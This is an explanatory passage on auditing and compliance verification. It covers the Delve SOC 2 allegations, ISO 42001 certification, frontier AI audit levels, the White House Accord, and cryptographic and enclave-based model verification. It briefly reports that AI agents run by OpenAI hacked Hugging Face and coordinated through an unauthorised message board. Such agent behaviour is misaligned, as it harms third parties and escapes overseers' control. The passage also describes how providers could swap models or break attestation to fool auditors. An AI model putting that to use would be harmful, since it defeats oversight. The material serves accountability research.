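The plaintiffs will also have to connect the certificates to the breach. Mercor itself was not a Delve customer, and the hackers got in by stealing the credentials used to publish LiteLLM's software. A genuine audit might have led LiteLLM to protect those credentials better, or it might have missed the weakness. LiteLLM dropped Delve, chose a competitor, Vanta, for its recertification, and announced the new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat the switch as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but a company in LiteLLM's position would probably have switched even if it believed the certificates were sound.

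Delve has suffered commercially even though there has been no finding against it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Inc. reported that several customers had announced moves to rivals. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable for it.

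### How suspicious are 259 clean reports?

The claim about security incidents is the easiest to examine with arithmetic. If each company has a probability p of a reportable incident during the period its report covers, and the companies' incidents are independent, the chance that all 259 honest reports are clean is:

(1 − p)^259

| Companies with a reportable incident | Chance of 259 clean reports |
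|---|---|
| 5% | About 2 in a million |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 77% |

If p is 5%, the clean record is almost impossible to explain as luck. At 1% it is unusual, and at 0.1% it is expected. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of p, and p might be low for several reasons.

The chance of a clean record depends partly on the period each report covers, which for security reports of this kind is often anything from three months to a year. If 5% of companies have a reportable incident in a year, only about 1.3% have one in any three months. If all 259 reports covered three months, the chance that none would include an incident is about 4%, more than 20,000 times higher than if they all covered a year.

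Another explanation is how the SOC 2 rules define a reportable incident. A report has to disclose an incident if it resulted from security measures that didn't work properly, or if it caused a serious failure to deliver what the company had promised its customers. A stolen laptop with an encrypted disk might not qualify. Many of Delve's customers were also young companies, which may have had few systems to attack and little ability to notice an attack and report it to their auditor. A company that does know about a break-in may not tell its auditor.

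The formula also assumes that incidents at different companies are independent. The LiteLLM attack shows why this can be wrong, since a single piece of malicious code can affect thousands of companies at once. When incidents cluster, long quiet periods are more common than the formula predicts. Differences in risk between companies don't help explain the clean record, because if the average risk is 5% and incidents are independent, a mix of safe and risky companies is slightly less likely to produce 259 clean reports than a group with identical risks.

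Even if the figure of 2 in a million is correct, it is the chance of seeing such a record if everyone had reported honestly, not the probability that Delve is innocent. It has to be compared with the chance of the same record under other explanations. If the true rate of incidents is 1%, a template that always stated "no incidents" would be about 13 times as likely as honest reporting to produce a clean record. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't distinguish a fraudulent template from lazy auditors who never asked about incidents, or from customers who never mentioned them. A search for oddities in hundreds of documents will also probably find some, and the accusers may have noticed the clean record first and then treated it as a test.

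The clean record, like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's pollution limit, is a reason to look further. In Gujarat, the researchers went back and measured the same chimneys. Here, an investigator could compare the 259 reports with public breach notices, insurance claims and the customers' incident logs. A report was wrong if it left out a reportable incident from the period it covered. Several such reports from the same auditor would be much stronger evidence than the calculation, though the investigator would still have to establish who knew.

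### Who certifies AI management systems?

Companies can also buy a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out what an AI management system should include, such as policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not establish that any particular model is safe or fair. The provider of the CV tool could have a sound procedure for measuring bias, follow it carefully, record a ratio of 83% and keep its certificate while it decided what to do.

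Private certification companies issue the certificates, not the organisations that write the standard, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany. The United Kingdom has UKAS, and in the United States the best known is ANAB, a non-profit. These bodies assess a certifier's competence and impartiality against a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and a newer one, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. They review the certifier's files and watch some of its audits. They also assess one another under an international agreement, so that a certificate from one country is acceptable in others.

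A certifier can operate without accreditation, and to a buyer its certificate may look much like an accredited certifier's. Delve was accused of sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas, according to Inc. A buyer can look up the certifier with the relevant accreditation body to confirm that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm accredited to certify information security may not be accredited for AI.

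Accreditation is a safeguard, but it leaves the basic incentive in place because the company still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this as a threat to impartiality. It requires certifiers to manage the threat and forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. They must also work out how long each audit needs and record their reasons, which makes it harder to sell an audit priced too low to be genuine.

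Other weaknesses from the earlier cases remain. The certifier normally agrees the dates of its visits with the client, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP. A certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits at least once a year, which the client also knows about in advance. The client proposes which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a provider could certify the department that builds its customer-service chatbot and leave out the one that builds the CV tool. The certificate should state this scope, but companies usually display the certification logo on their websites without it.

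Accreditation also differs from the back-checks in Gujarat. An auditor will probably be more careful than usual when an assessor from the accreditation body is in the room. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated some of the readings after the auditor had taken them, and the auditor didn't know in advance which ones they would repeat. Reviewing the certifier's files can catch missing paperwork, but an auditor who invents a finding can also write convincing notes about it.

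None of this is evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers approve false claims. The standard is new, and no study of its certificates is comparable to the one in Gujarat. An accreditation body could run one by sending a second team, unannounced, to a random fifth of newly certified companies to examine the same procedures and records. Certifiers would need to include a right of access in their contracts, and someone other than the certified companies would have to choose and pay the second team.

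## How independent are the outside checks on the leading AI companies?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, usually choose their own outside evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. They also decide how much each evaluator may see and for how long. Even an evaluator who takes no fee needs the company's permission to do most of the work.

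### What evaluators can see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the black-box access that any customer has, and only a few could examine a model early or in more depth. They worked under confidential contracts, and the companies could strongly influence when a test took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published. Most tests measured what a model could do or tended to do, and few looked at how the company made its safety decisions. Companies often updated a system without inviting the evaluators back.

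Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so an evaluator who published harsh findings risked not being invited back. The survey doesn't show that anyone softened a report for this reason, but readers would struggle to tell, because system cards often left out the testers' methods and sometimes their names.

A few checks went further. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and outsiders reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems. A rival doesn't depend on fees from the company it tests, but it may want to find fault, or may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment.

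Government testers don't depend on fees either. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and some companies have let government institutes read a model's written reasoning and internal documents. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US centre early access to new models for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

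These reviews may tell the public very little. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House declined in August to publish its framework for evaluating models. A month later, a group of policy advocates asked the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Buyers who don't know what the government tests for can't tell what a completed review means.

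### What the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
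| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
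| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independently chosen teams, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company states that its new model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and that it has no stronger model. An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests and might find that the model can help with such an attack. But the auditor would largely accept the company's word that customers get the model it tested, and that the company has no stronger one.

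An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and search the logs for unfavourable results that the company left out. The auditor would also compare statistical patterns in the answers to confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. This check could have exposed the difference between Meta's two Maverick models.

However, an AAL-2 auditor examines only a sample. If the company lists 40 versions of its models and one has no safeguards, an auditor who examines eight at random has a 20% chance of picking that version, but would have no chance of picking it if the company had left it off the list.

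At AAL-3, the auditor can look for missing models by checking how the company used its computing power. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs cover only 65 million, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 7 million. A company could still defeat this check by tampering with the monitoring software.

AAL-4 auditors would attack the monitoring itself, on the assumption that a rich and determined company will exploit any gap. Brundage and colleagues therefore say AAL-4 is the only level at which an auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter, though they concede in their detailed description that a wholly new trick might still work. They judged AAL-4 infeasible with current technology.

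When they wrote, the best practice was AAL-1, and they counted METR's review for Anthropic among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought that with prompt investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Some other professions wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit, so readers learn very little from a company's announcement of an "external audit" unless it states the level.

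Even an honest audit can give the wrong impression of a company. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled even though an internal model with wider permissions is not, or that the chatbot is secure even though thieves could copy the model from the company's research computers. A company can also loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

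Some of their 48 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would be natural candidates for this work. Their jobs give them a reason to favour more auditing, but also first-hand knowledge of the present limits.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, over several days. The agents coordinated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and California has since sued the company over the attack. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

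Two of the three investigators were METR staff, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and their inquiry covered events from 26 June to 13 July. They set out to understand what the agents did, a much narrower task than judging OpenAI's security or its managers' decisions.

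OpenAI was able to redact the report. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because someone outside OpenAI had seen the removed material and could judge whether it mattered. But the statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not any records the investigators never saw.

Critics have objected to OpenAI's conduct rather than METR's, arguing that the company imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing an invitation from the airline. OpenAI did let outsiders onto its premises and let them publish a report on an embarrassing failure, which is more than most evaluators get, but the next company to have an incident could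 refuse.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

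Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and a message could still have contained something OpenAI's policy forbade. The messages, the policy and METR's agreement with OpenAI would help settle the question. The dismissals came about six weeks after METR's report, but the timing doesn't show that the report led to them.

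Whoever is right, the dispute could make outside checks harder. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff to learn whether a company follows its written procedures, and employees who think a frank answer could get them fired will answer carefully. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and agreements that define in advance what auditors may examine. Such an agreement could also list what employees may tell the auditor and protect those who keep to the list from punishment. The company would then have a clear rule to enforce against real leaks.

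### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the government's later statements list under SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to:

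- monitor its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments that followed. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, but there is no deadline for the auditors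 to finish their work.

The published terms leave most of the important choices to the companies:

| Question | What the terms provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, provided the auditor is independent | What counts as independent, who is qualified, and what other business the auditor may do with the company |
| What may the auditor see? | The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Which models, records and staff it may examine, and for how long |
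| Who reads the findings? | The board committee | Whether the public or the government sees any of them |
| What happens after a bad report? | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problems | Any deadline for the repairs or penalty for ignoring them |

A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a three-week AAL-1 review and never publishing the result, or by hiring METR for a year and publishing everything. An outsider told only that the company had "hired an external auditor" couldn't tell which it had done.

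"Operating as intended" is an especially weak standard, because the company decides what it intends. A filter set to block 60% of requests for help with cyberattacks is operating as intended if it blocks 60%. PIP's breast implants also complied on paper. Under the deadlines, a company may choose its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The audited companies will also help write the rules, because the signatories will meet regularly to update safety standards.

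*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could fill some of the gaps if it had the power to demand the auditors' reports.

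The deadlines are still better than a general promise. From 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, how long the work will take and whether the auditor may publish, and customers can learn something even from a refusal to answer.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. Someone who copied a frontier model could use it without its safeguards, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several rivals might also carry ideas from one to another.

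Qualified auditors are scarce as well. An AAL-2 audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, company governance and sometimes biology. If all six companies want such a team by 31 December, some will probably have to settle for a weaker one.

Critics reply that a company can use secrecy selectively, by showing evaluators the model that behaves best and calling the rest confidential. Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and face legal penalties for leaks. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software from OpenMined that uses secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, but so far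 only on small systems that customers don't use.

Security is therefore a strong reason to control how auditors work, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide what they may conclude or publish. An auditor can report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. When a company withholds evidence from a financial auditor, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. This would require almost no extra resources, and refusing access would no longer be the safest choice for a company with something to hide.

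### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Gujarat's package of random assignment, central payment and back-checks would be harder to copy for frontier AI, mainly because there are so few companies and auditors.

Randomly assigning auditors would stop a company from shopping for a lenient one. But a company that disliked its auditor could still answer questions slowly and grant only the minimum access, so random assignment would also need a fixed standard of access. The draw would also have to match auditors' skills to the risks being tested, since a team of hacking experts can't judge a biology test. In one workable version, an outside body would draw from a list of qualified teams and allow the company one objection, for example over a conflict of interest.

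Auditors would also have trouble spreading their income across enough clients. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard in accounting scandals are warnings about auditors that rely on a few large clients. An auditor paid only by the accord's six signatories would get at least a sixth of its income, or about 17%, from one of them. If three auditors shared the six companies equally, each would lose half of its income from the signatories by offending one client. An auditor could reduce the risk by also working in other industries, but a large firm with many lines of business may want to sell the same AI company other services.

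Pooled fees would deal with this more directly. At the low end of the AAL-2 estimate, auditing all six companies once would cost about $6 million, and repeating a fifth of the work might add $1.2 million. The total would be about $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per company. An industry association shouldn't control the fund, because its members would all benefit from lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and they would require another source of funding at AAL-3. Insurers are one possible source, since they lose money if they insure a company based on a false report.

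Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the underpriced audits in Gujarat support the argument. Accreditation can also cause delays, as the EU's shortage of notified bodies for AI shows, and it doesn't change who pays the auditor.

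An "auditor of auditors" would check the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. With only six companies to cover, it could read every full audit report and repeat some of the tests in each, whereas inspectors of ordinary company audits have to pick a sample. Its staff would need access to the same secrets as the auditors, which would increase the risk of a leak.

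The record in finance suggests that oversight of AI auditors would bring only modest improvements. More than two decades after Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, American company audits still suffer from conflicts of interest and box-ticking, and the audited company normally pays for the audit. An overseer for AI audits could punish an auditor who ignored evidence, but that wouldn't enable a three-week black-box test to reveal a hidden model. The overseer would therefore have to set the minimum access that auditors get, as well as inspect their work. Until a government creates such a body, insurers, investors or charities could pay for independent reviews of the audits, if the AI companies agree to let the reviewers see them.

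## Can compliance evidence be checked without trusting the company?

Outsiders can use cryptography, special chips or statistics to check some compliance evidence without trusting the company, but no single method covers a whole compliance claim. For example, checking the 97% figure on the CV tool's model card involves four separate questions, and a provider that answers one honestly can still cheat on another.

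| Question | Tools that can help | What a provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that the auditor tested? | A cryptographic commitment to the model file | Sell a different model |
| Did the test run as stated? | Hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | Choose an easy test |
| Did the provider train the model as stated? | A proof of training | Pick convenient data, or train many models and discard most of them |
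| Is the same model serving users now? | Hardware attestation or a proof with each answer; statistical tests | Swap the model for a small share of requests |

### Commitments and signed records

A cryptographic commitment usually relies on a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A provider that publishes the code has therefore fixed the file's contents without revealing them. The provider of the CV tool and its examiner could use commitments like this:

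1. Before the test, the provider publishes the code of its model file. The examiner publishes the codes of the 1,000 CVs, the scoring program and a note of the pass mark. They post all four to a public log that someone else runs and dates.
2. The examiner runs the test.
3. The examiner writes a record with the four codes and the result, signs it digitally and posts it to the same log.
4. Three years later, an authority asks for the model file and calculates its code. If the code matches the one in the record, the provider has produced the file it committed to before the test.

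A very short file can be guessed from its code. If the note contained only "95%", anyone could calculate the code for each likely pass mark and see which one matched. The examiner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the note.

This procedure costs almost nothing. It would also fix a weakness in the AI Act, because a provider with a dated code in someone else's log couldn't write its threshold after seeing the results and then claim to have set it in advance.

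A digital signature shows whose key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but it doesn't show that the record is true. If a manager invents the 97%, commits to it and signs it, every later check of the commitment and signature will succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data from the web. Software can establish that a report of rain in New York came from a particular weather site, but not that it was raining.

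Commitments alone also do little to prevent selective reporting. A provider could commit to ten test results and later reveal only the best. An auditor who saw ten codes in the log could demand the other nine files, but if the provider ran the tests before committing to anything, the log need not show the unreported ones. Even a harmless update changes a model's code, so a mismatch shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters.

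### Running the audit in secure hardware

Someone still has to run the test honestly. One option is to run it in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The chip can produce a hardware attestation, a signed message that includes the code of the software in the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit in which the provider never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model:

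1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. An enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. A hardware attestation shows that the key belongs to an enclave running the approved software.
3. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts its model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the code of each file, runs the test and produces one overall result.
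5. The chip signs a message that links the result to those codes, and the enclave publishes it in a public registry.
6. When customers use the model later, it runs in another enclave, which first checks the model's code against the registry and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed message linking it to the audited model and its test result.

The last step addresses whether customers get the model that passed, a question ordinary audits leave open. The design also makes selective reporting harder, because the auditor has to send in the questions for every run. The provider can't secretly take the test ten times and publish the best score unless a friendly auditor helps.

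Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU) and limited memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

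| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, and adding the enclave about doubled the processor's cost. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes more than three and a half minutes, which is too slow for most customers. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

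The enclave doesn't seem to have caused the loss of accuracy, since the compressed model did about as well outside it. But compression weakens the audit, because the design lets a provider test a compressed model, prove that it came from the full one, and then sell the full one. In the prototype, the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on general knowledge, and they could differ on fairness too. A fairness score for the compressed CV tool would therefore be weak evidence about the full version, even with a detailed record of the compression from the chip.

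Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar record for individual decisions. The record would link an applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model and scoring rules, and the score. A rejected job applicant could use it to check whether the employer had used the declared tool on the whole CV. But Bicakci adds that attestation "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct".

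### Attacks on secure hardware

All of this depends on the chip. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how a small, cheap circuit board connected to the memory can undermine enclaves on Intel and AMD servers. The board makes the memory discard some of the data the processor sends. The old data stay in place and still decrypt properly, so the processor treats them as current. On one Intel system, TDX, the researchers used this to forge attestations. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), an attacker needs control of the server and a few minutes to install the board. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro, which isn't affected, but their design could also run on the systems that are.

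The researchers coordinated the disclosure with Intel and AMD. When other teams published similar attacks in 2025, both companies replied that these products were not designed to resist physical tampering. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers, but much less reassuring in an audit, where the party with a reason to cheat may own the data centre. A regulator could require the audit to run in a data centre that the provider doesn't control. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several makes of chip, so that a forger would have to break all of them, although a leak from any one could then expose the model and the questions.

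Another weakness is that an attestation identifies the software but not the server's location, so customers may not know which machine they are talking to. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine enclave and then divert the customer's data to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the diversion. A dishonest AI provider might use the same method to show customers an attestation from the audited machine while a cheaper machine answered their questions.

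### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a chip. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend puts them behind their back, shows them to you again, and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

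A provider can prove an AI model's calculation in a similar way. It first commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Software turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and encodes all the intermediate values so that one false step would spoil a large share of the encoded data. The provider commits to these data before it learns which parts the verifier will check. A few hundred random checks then make a false proof extremely unlikely to pass.

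Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for audits of this kind. Their main example is a bank that has to prove that its credit scores came from an approved model, without revealing the model. On a desktop-class Apple computer, they measured these times:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple income predictor | 110 | 0.6 seconds |
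| Small credit model | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Image classifiers | 415,000 to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds |

The verifier took about 0.15 seconds to check a proof for either of the two small models. Running the income predictor without a proof took about five millionths of a second, so the proof made it more than 100,000 times slower. Proofs for a small CV-scoring model with 7,800 parameters could still be generated for 1,000 CVs in about 12 minutes, which is fast enough for a yearly audit.

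The provider can also prove only a sample of its results, which takes less time but gives weaker protection. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved a random one in a hundred predictions, the average proving time per prediction fell to about six milliseconds. If a provider used the wrong model for 100 of 1,000 decisions and had to prove 10 of the 1,000, chosen at random, it would escape detection about 35% of the time.

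The researchers warn of a "deployment integrity gap", which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Their proofs apply to the model the provider committed to, so a dishonest provider could keep proving things about the approved model while its customers used another one. To close this gap, the provider would also need to supply proofs or attestations for the live service.

ZkAudit, an earlier system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, covers training as well as use. It can check properties of secret training data, such as whether the data contain copyrighted material. It has worked on an image classifier and a recommendation model, both far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots.

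### Proofs for large language models

By late 2026, the largest model with published proofs appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs come from FlashProve, a system that Anthropic built with academic researchers and presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). One purpose is to let customers check that a provider, or a company that routes requests between providers, hasn't quietly substituted another model.

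| System | Largest model proved | Speed | Does it keep the model secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Most of these figures come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes the second system and compares it with the others. The parameter count rose from 13 billion to 400 billion in two years, but the proofs are still expensive and cover less than a customer might assume.

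*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. Proving a random 1% of passages would add roughly 70% to 95% to that processing time. By default, each proof checks only the most likely next token after a passage. Another option checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short, because the shortened reply passes as a complete one.

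Sable proves a whole reply, including where it stops, for about 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Proving a test of 1,000 questions, at 4,096 tokens per question, would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours, so computing cost is not the main obstacle to an audit backed by such proofs. Solberg designed Sable for models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model.

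A more serious obstacle is that both systems' proofs apply to a modified model. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that can vary from run to run, so the researchers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. This changes the model slightly. In Solberg's tests, the converted model's preferred next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, and its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. The proofs would cover the model customers use only if the provider sold the converted version.

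Song, an independent researcher, proposes to avoid this by leaving the live service unchanged and proving random pieces of its calculations afterwards, allowing for normal rounding. The provider would have to prove 315 random samples, 105 from each of three groups. If half the work in a group were wrong, the chance of all 105 samples missing it would be 1 in 2^105. The chance has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep making proofs in private until the random samples happened to miss the bad parts. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts.

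Because the method relies on sampling, a provider could get just under half of the calculations in every reply wrong and still pass at the default settings. Song argues that the check would still catch common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, because they affect nearly all of the calculations. Lowering the tolerated share of errors to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the cost. So far Song has produced complete proofs mainly for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds at a weaker security setting, and has tried only parts of the method on larger models.

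*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and proposes checking only the values along selected paths through the model. The provider can commit to a whole calculation in about six milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one by a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the newer method's proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and any single check can miss an error outside the selected paths.

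### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to show that a model resulted from a stated procedure and dataset. It could catch a provider that edited a trained model by hand to change one person's result, because the stated procedure wouldn't have produced the edited weights.

Proving all of a large training run is still far from practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token sample took 15.7 seconds for its smallest model (0.125 billion parameters) and 130.6 seconds for its largest (13 billion), plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Developers commonly train a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens or more. At the measured speed, proving a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment, so a verifier would have to check small random samples instead.

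Even a complete proof would not show whether the data were any good. Suppose the CV tool's provider trained it on ten years of a client's hiring decisions, in which managers had regularly turned down qualified women. The provider could prove that it used exactly these records and followed its stated procedure, and the tool would still have learned to turn down qualified women. Someone could also have altered the records before the provider committed to them.

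A provider could test many models until one happened to pass, then produce a valid proof for that model without revealing the others. To detect this, the auditor would still need a search plan registered in advance or independent records of how much computing the provider used.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer who gets neither attestations nor proofs can still look for statistical signs of a swapped model. A swap is hardest to detect when it affects only some requests, since most of the answers are genuine. Honest services can also give different answers from the same model, because they may adjust how predictable its answers are, discourage repetition or add their own instructions.

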